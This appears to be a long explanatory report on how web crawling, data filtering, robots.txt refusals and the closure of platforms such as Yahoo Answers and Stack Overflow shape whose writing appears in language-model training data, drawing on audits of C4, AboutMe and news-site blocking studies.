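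Much web text expresses no one's views. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audits C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 Common Crawl archive. Google's patent search site supplied more of the text than any other site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so much of the text in those patents is probably machine-translated.

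The choice of outlets can also change how positively a corpus describes groups of people. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Of these words, 73.2 percent were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7 percent near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles within C4, and there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering model built on C4 also linked "Jewish" with good qualities more often than "Arab", across 294,000 questions that made it choose between two ethnicities. The match suggests a link, though Dodge and colleagues note that they have not shown that the text caused the model's answers.

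### Languages and their speakers

Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content". Its statistics count pages by their main language, using a detector that recognises 160 languages. People who write online in any of the several thousand other languages do not show up in the figures.

It is hard to say how much of the bias comes from the crawler and how much from the web, because estimates of each language's share of the web disagree. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026 and Spanish, in second place, at 6 percent. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, estimates that English accounts for 20 percent of web pages, Chinese for 19 percent and Hindi for 3.8 percent. W3Techs counts websites and OBDILCI counts pages, so a site that offers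 its pages in ten languages can count very differently in each. The estimates also depend on which sites are included. OBDILCI's figure for Chinese drops from 19 percent to under 3 percent among the million most visited sites on one popular ranking.

For many smaller languages, the shortage is so large that these disputes hardly affect it. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically compiled table that nobody has checked, lists Gujarati with 0.0127 percent of pages in a 2026 crawl and about 65.5 million native speakers, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. If both figures are right, Gujarati's share of pages is about a sixtieth of its share of the population. In an archive of 2.14 billion pages, that is one page for every 240 speakers. Amharic, with about 35 million native speakers, has one for about every 350.

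Some of those speakers write in English instead and could appear in an English-only corpus, but few seem to. Dodge and colleagues located the servers behind 175,000 C4 pages and found 51.3 percent of them in the United States. India had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1 percent, Pakistan 0.06 percent and Nigeria 0.03 percent, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. Server location exaggerates the imbalance, because a Nigerian business may well rent space in an American data centre. India's third place in AboutMe, which relies on what site owners write about themselves, suggests that English pages from India are less scarce than the server count implies.

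### A list of forbidden words

Developers then remove most of what the crawler collected. The early audits of this step cover filters from 2019 to 2023. C4's filters are the easiest to follow because they are simple rules. They delete any line that has fewer than three words or lacks a final punctuation mark, so the childminder's lines disappear if she leaves out her full stops. They also delete any page with fewer than five sentences and any page that a language detector is less than 99 percent sure is English.

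Another rule deletes every page that contains any word from a list of "bad" words. The list began as a way to keep a search engine from suggesting obscenities, and it includes "sex". The rule would delete an entire forum thread about pregnancy if one member asked about the sex of her baby.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents (8 percent), which contained 21 percent of the text. The deleted documents were more than three times as long as those that remained, presumably because a longer document is more likely to contain a listed word. They then grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents by vocabulary. Only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual, while other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

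They also checked 22 kinds of reference to identity, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be deleted. In a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these deletions were therefore the kind the developers wanted, but the rest included pages about same-sex marriage and dating. Without those pages, pornography that the list missed makes up a larger share of what a model sees about gay people.

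To estimate whose English the list removed, Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model of dialect. Other researchers had trained it on 60 million tweets, using census data on the places the tweets came from.

| Most likely dialect of the page | Share removed by the word list | Share of finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
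| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The last column shows how scarce African American English is in C4. Most of that shortage arose before the word list was applied, from who publishes web pages, how they write there, and C4's other rules. Working backwards from the table, the dialect made up only about 0.11 percent of pages before the list, compared with 0.07 percent after. The dialect model also measures style rather than authorship. A Black journalist who writes standard newspaper English counts as White-aligned, so the table cannot show what share of C4's authors are Black.

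### A classifier tested on school newspapers

For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI scored pages with a classifier instead. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, using Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as positive examples and random Common Crawl pages as negative ones. Their version uses counts of words and short phrases to estimate the probability that a page belongs with the positive examples. It correctly classified about 92 percent of new pages.

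To find out whose writing scores well, the researchers compared texts of one kind from places with known characteristics. They collected 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools and matched the schools to census data. They then used a regression on 968 of the schools to estimate how each characteristic was related to a newspaper's average score when the others were held constant.

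A school in an entirely urban county scored 6.9 percentage points higher than one in an entirely rural county. Scores also rose by 1 point with each doubling of local house prices and with each 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. These modest effects add up because the advantages tend to occur together. For example, one school might be in a city where 60 percent of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $800,000, and another in a rural county where the figures are 15 percent and $100,000. The regression predicts that the city school's paper would score about 12.6 points higher. But all the characteristics together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

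Subject and style made a larger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Each doubling of length raised the score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. A short first-person post about the price of childcare is therefore at a disadvantage wherever its author lives.

Gururangan and colleagues found little sign that the score tracked some other kind of merit, which might have made such a penalty acceptable. Articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as unreliable scored about as high as articles from reliable ones. Scores on 12,100 essays from an English exam were only weakly correlated with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on which question the candidate had answered. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below amateur fan fiction.

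GPT-3's developers sampled pages at random according to each page's classifier score instead of applying a fixed cut-off, so pages with lower scores were less likely to be included. The classifier therefore helped determine each writer's response propensity, or chance of appearing in the data.

### Ten filters tested on ten million websites

School newspapers are an unusual kind of text, and Lucy and colleagues designed AboutMe partly to test filters on a much wider range of writers. They ran one random page from each site through ten filters that developers had used for models such as GPT-3, LLaMA and Gopher. For most of the filters, they examined whose pages a developer would remove by cutting the lowest-scoring tenth, and whose would remain if the developer kept only the highest-scoring tenth. A filter unrelated to occupation would put about 10 percent of every occupation's pages in the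 lowest tenth and about 10 percent in the highest.

| What the classifier learned to treat as good | Often in the top tenth | Often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Correspondents (38%), game developers (37%) | Home inspectors (33%), realtors (24%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers (43%), data scientists (35%) | Home inspectors (31%), realtors (26%) |
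| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) | Quilters (25%), crafters (24%) |
| Wikipedia | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | Wedding planners (21%), dental assistants (20%) |

Each classifier gives high scores to people like those who wrote, or are described in, the texts it was trained to favor. Reddit users share links about software and games, so software and game developers score well. The classifier trained on Wikipedia puts people who call themselves "momma" or "mama" in the bottom tenth about twice as often as chance would predict. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower, though the relationship was small.

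Much of this skew is due to subject matter. In regressions on the scores, many topics had stronger effects than a writer's region or whether the site belonged to a person or an organisation, especially for the quality classifiers. This makes the skew somewhat easier to correct, because developers can identify topics from a page's text, count them and adjust for them, whereas they usually have no record of the writer's income or upbringing.

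Individuals' pages fared better on average than organisations' pages under every filter, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can pay editors. Gopher's rules on length, repetition and symbols, for example, removed 28.3 percent of organisations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals'. Organisations publish more short, repetitive product pages, and removing some of these makes a corpus more like a sample of people in this respect. Also contrary to the researchers' expectations, pages from richer countries did not score significantly higher than pages from poorer ones.

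Geography did affect the results of the language detectors, which are meant only to identify English. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the pages mixed English with Chinese or another local language. Others were entirely in English, but the detector mistook names of people, products and places for another language. For all four detectors, pages from Asia still had the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues allowed for topic and length. Pages written in English can therefore be excluded from an English corpus, and the people at risk are often from countries that supply few English pages to begin with.

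### The case for filtering

Developers have strong reasons to filter. A model trained on raw archives would use much of its capacity to learn boilerplate, pornography and hate speech that developers don't want it to produce. The archives are also too large for human editors to filter by hand. C4's rules, excluding its word list, cut the 1.1 billion English documents in its source archive to 395 million. GPT-3's developers reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

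An unfiltered crawl would not be a fair sample of humanity either, because it gives the most weight to whoever publishes the most pages, and spammers and online shops publish many. Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is inevitable. They object mainly to developers treating one notion of quality as neutral and not explaining their choices. Dodge and colleagues advise against filtering with word lists at all, because the lists can remove medical articles along with abuse and miss abuse that uses polite words.

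Filtering can also harm the models it is meant to improve. A 2021 study by Leo Gao, which both Gururangan and colleagues and Lucy and colleagues cite, found that filtering too aggressively with a classifier like GPT-3's made models worse at some tasks. Lucy and colleagues also point out that some people would rather keep their work out of training data, so removal is not always a loss for the writer.

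### What newer filters change

The filters behind Olmo 3 rank pages for quality only against others on the same topic. They compare a page about quilting with other quilting pages rather than with news reports, which should remove much of the bias against whole subjects that Lucy and colleagues measured. Some of that bias can return because the mixture of topics favours science, mathematics and software.

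Olmo 3's examples of good writing, unlike GPT-3's, are mostly explanations and conversations in which "I" and "you" are common, so the penalty for those words may have shrunk or reversed.

When developers drop the lowest 40 percent of a topic's pages and repeat the top 5 percent, as in the Olmo 3 example, small differences in score can have large effects even though pages are ranked within topics. Suppose that most writers' scores follow a bell curve, and that a small group's scores follow the same curve shifted down by 0.3 standard deviations. The two curves would overlap almost entirely, yet 52 percent of the small group's pages would be dropped, compared with 40 percent of everyone else's. Only 2.6 percent of the group's pages would be repeated, compared with 5 percent of everyone else's, which would cut the group's share of the repeated text by about half.

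Outsiders can test whether any real group faces a shift of that size under the new classifier. Using the code the Allen Institute released, a researcher could run the AboutMe pages or the school newspapers through the same steps and count whose text remains.

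## Which websites refuse AI crawlers

Site owners can refuse a crawler before their pages reach any filter, and many have done so since 2023. Researchers can track these refusals because the Internet Archive keeps dated copies of the robots.txt files that state them. Refusal has spread quickly but unevenly. It is common among large news sites but was still rare among small sites when researchers last sampled them in 2024.

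### The first year of refusals

OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot in August 2023 and told site owners how to block it. In September Google introduced Google-Extended, a name that owners can list in robots.txt to keep their pages out of AI training but in Google's search results. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, covers the months before and after these announcements.

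The researchers sampled domains from three open web corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each corpus and added 10,000 chosen at random from the 10.1 million domains that all three share. They collected monthly copies of each domain's robots.txt file and terms of service, covering January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a domain's text as restricted if its robots.txt file completely blocked at least one crawler run by one of five AI developers, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive.

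In about a year, the restricted share of all tokens rose from roughly 1 percent to at least 5 percent. Among the domains that supply the most text, it rose from under 3 percent to more than 25 percent. These domains differ from the rest of the web in several ways that help explain the gap.

| Share of domains that | 100 largest | 2,000 largest | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut out an AI crawler in robots.txt | 38.4% | 26.5% | 3.4% |
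| Restrict crawling or AI use in their terms | 64.1% | 51.2% | 15.7% |
| Have a paywall | 31.8% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Carry advertisements | 54.6% | 53.2% | 5.4% |
| Publish news | 45.6% | 50.0% | 5.3% |

A newspaper that sells subscriptions or advertising loses money if people get its reporting from a chatbot. A plumber with a website has little to lose and may gain customers if an assistant recommends the business. By April 2024, nearly 45 percent of the tokens from large news sites came from sites that refused AI crawlers, up from 3 percent a year earlier. *Consent in Crisis* therefore predicts that crawls that respect robots.txt will contain less text from news sites and forums, and more from organisations and online shops.

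Losing 5 percent of a corpus's tokens can shift its overall balance of opinion only a little, but the shift could be much larger on subjects that people argue about mainly in the news.

These totals overstate the loss for most individual developers, because few sites refuse everyone. Among C4's largest domains, sites that refused OpenAI supplied 25.9 percent of the tokens. The figure was 13.3 percent for Common Crawl, 9.8 percent for Google's AI crawler and 4.1 percent for Meta's. A developer who relied on Common Crawl would have lost about half as much as OpenAI. Owners have to name each crawler they want to refuse, and they probably overlook the less well-known ones. Some also use the wrong names. The audit found that 4.5 percent of websites disallowed "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names Anthropic does not recognise, but did not disallow ClaudeBot, the crawler it documents.

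According to the audit, 45 percent of C4 comes from sites whose terms of service restrict crawling. Such terms don't physically block crawlers, and most crawlers copy pages regardless. Many of the terms also predate chatbots, since terms that name generative AI began to spread only in 2024. Some publishers have since made their terms more specific. *Publishers versus bots* (Ponsford, 2026) describes how Candr Media, which publishes the product-testing site Trusted Reviews, adopted terms that allow crawling only for search. These more specific terms may help a publisher in court.

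### Reliable news and misinformation

If all news sites refused AI crawlers equally often, developers would have less news but the same mixture of it. To test whether reputable and misinformation sites refuse equally often, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues selected 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news sources by hand. They then searched each site's robots.txt file for the names of 63 AI crawlers.

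Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones completely refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and the misinformation sites named fewer than one. Misinformation sites were also less likely to have a robots.txt file. Among all sites still online, with or without the file, the refusal rates were about 58 percent for reputable sites and 7 percent for misinformation sites.

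Reputable sites quickly became more likely than misinformation sites to refuse AI crawlers. In September 2023, a month after GPTBot's announcement, 23 percent of reputable sites refused an AI crawler. That share rose to 50 percent by January 2024 and nearly 60 percent by May 2025. Over the whole period, the share among misinformation sites rose only from 4.6 to 9.2 percent.

Reputable sites tend to be more popular, so they may simply have more staff to maintain such files. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the popularity rankings of the reputable and misinformation sites that refused. The rankings looked similar within roughly the 10,000 most visited websites but diverged below that, and the researchers concluded that popularity alone does not explain the gap. Popularity may well explain part of it, since four of the 14 very popular misinformation sites they could inspect refused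 an AI crawler. That rate of 29 percent is about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general, though 14 sites are too few for a reliable estimate.

A second test weakens the contrast. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each homepage under an ordinary user-agent name of their own, and then under the names ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI, to find out how many sites block AI crawlers at the server regardless of what their robots.txt files allow.

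| Sites whose server turned away | Reputable news | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| Both | 16.9% | 9.8% |

Misinformation sites blocked ClaudeBot as often as reputable sites did. But only one of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both names also disallowed them in robots.txt, compared with nearly half of the reputable sites that blocked both. Perhaps a hosting or security company applied the block for many of these misinformation sites, and the sites themselves never made a decision about AI. Either way, the two groups differ less in whether they block Anthropic's crawler than in their robots.txt rules.

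Common Crawl's crawler is called CCBot. In May 2025, 48 percent of the reputable sites refused it, compared with 3 percent of the misinformation sites. If misinformation sites supplied 5 percent of the news text in a corpus and every site that refuses CCBot then dropped out, the misinformation share would rise to about 9 percent, assuming the sites that left were of average size. Later filters might not correct this, since the quality classifier that Gururangan and colleagues tested did not favour reliable outlets. This calculation only concerns access, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training data or make claims about how models behave.

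### Countries, types of publisher and politics

Refusal also varies by country. Richard Fletcher's study for the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford covered the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries at the end of 2023. Overall, 48 percent blocked OpenAI's crawlers and 24 percent blocked Google's AI crawler. In the United States, 79 percent blocked OpenAI, compared with 20 percent in Mexico and Poland (three of the 15 sites in each country). The share blocking Google ranged from 60 percent in Germany to 7 percent in Poland and Spain.

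Fletcher concludes that outlets in the Global North were generally more likely to block AI crawlers. This counteracts one of the older imbalances in web corpora, because the abundant American news is harder to collect than Mexican news. The effect on an English corpus is probably small, since a language filter would remove most Mexican news anyway.

Fifty-seven percent of newspapers and magazines blocked OpenAI, compared with 48 percent of television and radio broadcasters and 31 percent of outlets that began online. Print publishers sell the text itself, so they have the most to lose when someone else reuses it. Their refusal could remove from training data the views of their journalists and also of the people they quote, some of whom never write online. Someone quoted in a local newspaper about nursery fees, for example, might appear nowhere else on the public web.

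In January 2024, *Wired* reported that nearly nine in ten of 44 leading US news sites blocked AI crawlers, but that none of the top right-wing outlets in the data, including Fox News, Breitbart and the Daily Caller, did so. The data came from Originality AI, which makes software for detecting AI-written text. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' figures cannot confirm or refute this political split, because their group of reputable sites excludes those that Media Bias/Fact Check places firmly on the left or right.

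A newer count suggests that the split has become less clear. Tobitt (2026), *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reports that Buzzstream, a public relations platform, analyzed almost 100 leading British and American news sites. The right-leaning Fox News, GB News and Drudge Report allowed all 11 AI crawlers that Buzzstream checked, as Fox News had before. But the New York Post, the Daily Telegraph and the Daily Mail, which also lean right, blocked all 11. The Independent and Politico, which are not right-wing, allowed them all.

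The type of publisher may explain this pattern better than politics does. The three right-leaning sites that blocked everything belong to newspapers, while Fox News and GB News are broadcasters and the Drudge Report mostly links to other sites. The Telegraph's head of search told Buzzstream that publishers block AI crawlers because AI companies send them few readers and won't pay for the content. The list covers only the largest sites, so it doesn't show whether smaller right-wing sites remain more open than smaller left-wing ones.

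In the January 2026 analysis, 79 percent of the sites blocked at least one crawler used for training. Two years earlier, the trade publication Press Gazette found that 61 of 106 leading sites (58 percent) blocked at least one AI crawler. The two counts used different lists of sites and crawlers, so the size of the increase is approximate. Only nine of the 50 largest sites in the 2026 analysis allowed CCBot, so Common Crawl is a poor source of recent articles from the biggest British and American outlets.

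The rate is lower across the wider web. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (2026) found that nearly four in ten of the world's top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. Zyte sells web-scraping tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its figure is plausible. At the start of 2024, Originality AI's tracker showed that about a third of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked OpenAI.

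### From blocklists to allowlists

Most of these refusals rely on lists of names. An owner who wants to refuse every AI company must learn about each new crawler and add it. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found three sites that each refused 54 crawlers, all three of them run by the same Arkansas newspaper group. An allowlist reverses the rule by naming the crawlers that may enter and refusing all others:

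```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

These lines admit only Google's search crawler. In June 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reported that Reuters and Time had moved to allowlists. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that the Journal followed in November, and that automated visits to publishers' sites now rival visits from human readers.

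An allowlist keeps out crawlers the owner has never heard of, which a blocklist would let in, so little-known AI developers lose the advantage they had in 2024. University researchers and web archives can lose access too, unless the owner thinks to approve them. *Consent in Crisis* had already found that some owners, tired of listing AI crawlers, blocked all crawlers instead.

Many website owners never edit a robots.txt file but can still refuse AI crawlers through a company that handles their traffic. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, introduced a single switch for blocking AI crawlers in July 2024 and offered it to all customers, including those on its free plan. In July 2025 it began blocking these crawlers by default on newly added sites. Unlike robots.txt, Cloudflare's block does not depend on the crawler's cooperation, although a crawler that disguises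 itself can still get through.

Platform defaults that block AI crawlers could matter more than any publisher's decision, since most website owners in Lawenda's Slovak data kept their platform's setting. Only 3.4 percent of the randomly chosen domains in *Consent in Crisis* refused an AI crawler in 2024, and a default could raise that figure even if the owners had no opinion about AI.

### A shared signal for refusing training

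On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a shared way to refuse AI training. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had written the proposal, and he said that his company had begun to support it too. As Kelley explains in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, the proposal keeps the existing grammar of robots.txt but puts a purpose where the name of a crawler would normally go. One of his examples refuses training on a whole site except its press kit:

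```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The lines concern what a company may do with a page after fetching it, so an owner who wants to keep a crawler out must still block it. No existing robots.txt file contains the new signal. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that a general rule with an asterisk does not count, so even a site with an allowlist would have to add these lines to state a preference about training.

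The companies will start at different times and will not all interpret the signal the same way. They differ mainly on grounding, which means giving a model current web pages to draw on while it writes an answer.

| Company | When it will honour the signal | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Owners choose separately about grounding |
| Google | Early 2027 | The signal also refuses grounding in Gemini apps, unless the site has its own rule for Google-Extended |
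| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Existing rules for its crawlers remain in force |
| Anthropic | Work has begun, but no date | |

Most of these dates come from *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026), and OpenAI's schedule comes from its own *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. Meta has not committed to the proposal. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has not endorsed it. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, argues that the lack of endorsement may hardly matter if enough site owners adopt the opt-out, because the largest search and AI companies have already agreed to read it.

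Owners mainly benefit by no longer having to keep up with a growing list of names. However, owners who use the signal alone give up some visibility in Google's Gemini apps. Fletcher suggested that some publishers hesitated to block Google's AI crawler in 2023 because they feared it would hurt their place in search results. That fear appears unfounded, since PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reports that Google-Extended does not affect search ranking.

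Critics object to the proposal's default. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for publishers, interprets the proposal as allowing training unless the owner objects. Under that rule, text stays available for training if its owner has never heard of the opt-out signal.

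Making refusal easier will probably reduce the amount of available text, but it could also make the remaining text less skewed. Large news sites now refuse far more often than small sites. If small sites catch up, this difference will shrink, much as the bias disappeared in the two-group example when group A withdrew to group B's level. The result depends on which small sites start refusing, because an easy setting that only English-speaking owners know about would create a new imbalance.

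Site owners, rather than writers, still set the shared signal. Microsoft will let owners set a training preference for a single page, so the owner of the childminder's forum could in principle let whoever starts a thread decide for that page. But the people who reply would still have no say.

### How refused text can still reach a model

A site's text may still end up in a model even if the site refuses crawlers, because some crawlers ignore robots.txt, though the major ones mostly obey it. In June 2024, journalists accused the AI search company Perplexity of ignoring it. The next month, 26 reputable news sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' data withdrew the partial access they had given Perplexity's crawler.

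Such cases may matter less for training data than the headlines suggest. *Consent in Crisis* notes that the accusations at the time appeared to involve systems that fetched pages to answer a user's question, which some companies treat as separate from collecting text for training. Developers also have a growing legal reason to comply. Cooper writes that most of the largest American and European developers have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to respect machine-readable preferences.

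According to late-2026 figures from ScalePost, a company that tracks AI traffic, the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to more than 50 publishers' sites in 30 days. Abu-Fadel reports that only 0.15 percent of the requests were for robots.txt. That percentage does not show whether the crawlers complied, because a crawler can read the file once and then fetch hundreds of pages under its rules. Site owners also cause some failures themselves. Anthony Katsur, who heads the advertising industry's standards body IAB Tech Lab, told a London conference in January 2026 that publishers' robots.txt files contain many typing errors and faulty settings.

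Site owners have less control over copies of their text on other websites. The Associated Press refused every crawler that Buzzstream checked, but it also sells its stories to other news sites, and crawlers can copy them from any of those sites that admit crawlers. Bloggers quote articles at length, and some companies scrape pages and sell the text. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that works with publishers, told the news site Digiday that the four companies behind the shared signal have not promised to avoid such sellers or to stop using Common Crawl. If an owner relies on that signal alone, CCBot could therefore still copy the site, and a developer could get the text from Common Crawl's archive.

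Old archives weaken refusals further. Many of the Common Crawl archives used to train Olmo 3 predate GPTBot. A newspaper that has refused CCBot since late 2023 can still be present through articles from the previous ten years. Refusal mainly removes such a site's recent text, so the model may learn what a paper's columnists thought about childcare in 2015 but not what they think now. This matters most on questions where opinion has changed. Developers can apply current refusals to old archives, as some do when they train models only on permitted text, but robots.txt doesn't require it.

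Finally, publishers can block AI crawlers and sell access to their content instead. Axel Springer, the German media group, made one of the first such deals with OpenAI in 2023, covering the use of its news in answers to users' questions. *The New York Times*, which blocked every crawler in the January 2026 analysis, had agreed in 2025 to let Amazon train models on its articles. A robots.txt refusal can therefore be part of a negotiation. Katsur urged publishers to block crawlers for this reason, arguing that no market can develop while the content is free.

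A licensing deal such as Amazon's gives text only to the developer that signs it, not to rivals or to research institutes that publish their training data, so the gaps caused by refusal will differ from model to model. The gaps will probably be largest in open corpora, which are the ones researchers can inspect. Researchers who audit an open corpus may therefore overestimate how much recent journalism is missing from a commercial model's training data.

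Large publishers are also in a better position to negotiate than small ones. A collective licence could help small publishers. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* that in November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to sign such a licence with the Internet Licensing Collective. But the agreement pays for content used in AI search, so it is not evidence that small publishers' text will return to training data.

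Meta tried to obtain rights more broadly, through commercial terms that would have let it crawl and train on the websites of businesses that use its products. Publishers objected together, and Meta postponed the terms by a month (Guaglione, 2026, *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback*).

The largest user platforms, such as Reddit, can sell AI developers access to what their members write, but a small parents' forum has little chance of doing so. If the forum's owner refuses crawlers, its members' new posts will be missing from the training data of every developer that obeys the refusal, unless someone copies them elsewhere.

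## What is lost when platforms close or empty out

A site that refuses crawlers still exists, and its owner can let them back in. The loss is harder to reverse when a company shuts down its platform or the members stop writing. Such losses mostly affect people who, like the childminder, write only on platforms that someone else owns.

### When a platform shuts down

Yahoo Answers opened in 2005 and let anyone with an account ask or answer a question about anything. Yahoo stopped accepting posts on 20 April 2021 and took the site down two weeks later. Members had until the end of June to request a copy of what they had written.

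Much of the text survives because volunteers copied pages into the Internet Archive before the closure, and older Common Crawl archives hold some too. Developers cannot recover threads that nobody copied, or anything the members would have written later.

Nobody appears to have measured who the site's last members were or how many of them went on to write in public elsewhere. The second question matters more for later models, because what former members write on Reddit may still enter a training corpus, while what they write in a private chat group falls in the coverage gap.

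### Pages that disappear one at a time

Web text is more often lost page by page than through the closure of a whole site. For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, tried in October 2023 to open almost a million addresses from Common Crawl's archives for 2013 to 2023. A quarter no longer worked, usually because the page had gone while the site was still running. The loss was 38 percent for pages from 2013 and already 8 percent for pages from 2023.

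Pew also followed nearly five million public posts on Twitter, now X, from the spring of 2023. Within about three months, 18 percent were no longer visible, mostly because the whole account had been made private, suspended or deleted. Among posts in Turkish or Arabic, over 40 percent had disappeared. Pew did not sort the vanished web pages by author, so it is unknown whether forum posts disappear faster than, say, company pages.

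The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps copies of many vanished pages, but some sites now block it. Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's*, cites a *Wired* count of 241 sites that block the archive's crawler, including 23 news organisations. The publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive instead of from them. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, says it has controls against large-scale copying.

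These blocks also make missing text harder to study, because researchers have relied on the archive to trace robots.txt refusals and estimate how much of the web is machine-written.

### When the contributors leave

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, is still online, but few people ask anything there now. Users posted 1,442 questions in July 2026, down more than 99 percent from 207,204 in March 2014, the site's busiest month (PPC Land, *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*).

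Posting on Stack Overflow began to decline well before chatbots. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) reports about 110,000 questions and answers a week in 2016 and 60,000 in 2022. Six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the weekly total was about 40,000. To separate ChatGPT's effect from the earlier decline, the researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two served Russian and Chinese programmers, who had limited access to ChatGPT, and two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT then handled poorly. After six months, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to those sites.

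Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that this comparison cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from that of anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. The objection is reasonable, but whatever caused the fall, model developers who want recent text have fewer questions to collect.

Researchers disagree about who left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues sorted posts by how often the author had posted before, and found that posting fell by similar amounts among first-time posters and people with more than 100 posts. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that newer members left first. Both results could be right, because Burtch and colleagues looked only at who asked questions,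 and measured account age rather than experience. A member who joined in 2012 and has posted twice counts as inexperienced by the first measure and as established by the second.

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) grouped 926,739 members by their activity in the year before ChatGPT's release. About 95 percent had posted fewer than ten times. Among the rest, people who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more after the release, and their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. People who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers.

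The questions people ask on Stack Overflow have also changed. Neha Sharma and a co-author examined 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that those combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent while others declined. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) warns that the remaining members who work in several languages may become "an increasingly expert and unrepresentative slice". The site's recent text is therefore a poor guide to what programmers in general ask.

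None of these studies recorded the sex, nationality or politics of the people who left. Losing programming questions probably has little direct effect on models' values, because they contain few opinions on subjects such as childcare. The loss would be greater if a parents' forum emptied in the same way.

### Reddit's members stayed, but access closed

Reddit shows little sign of such an exodus. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities, where a chatbot is a weaker substitute. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posting in the advice communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby ones. The margin of error includes zero but rules out a relative fall of more than 3.4 percent.

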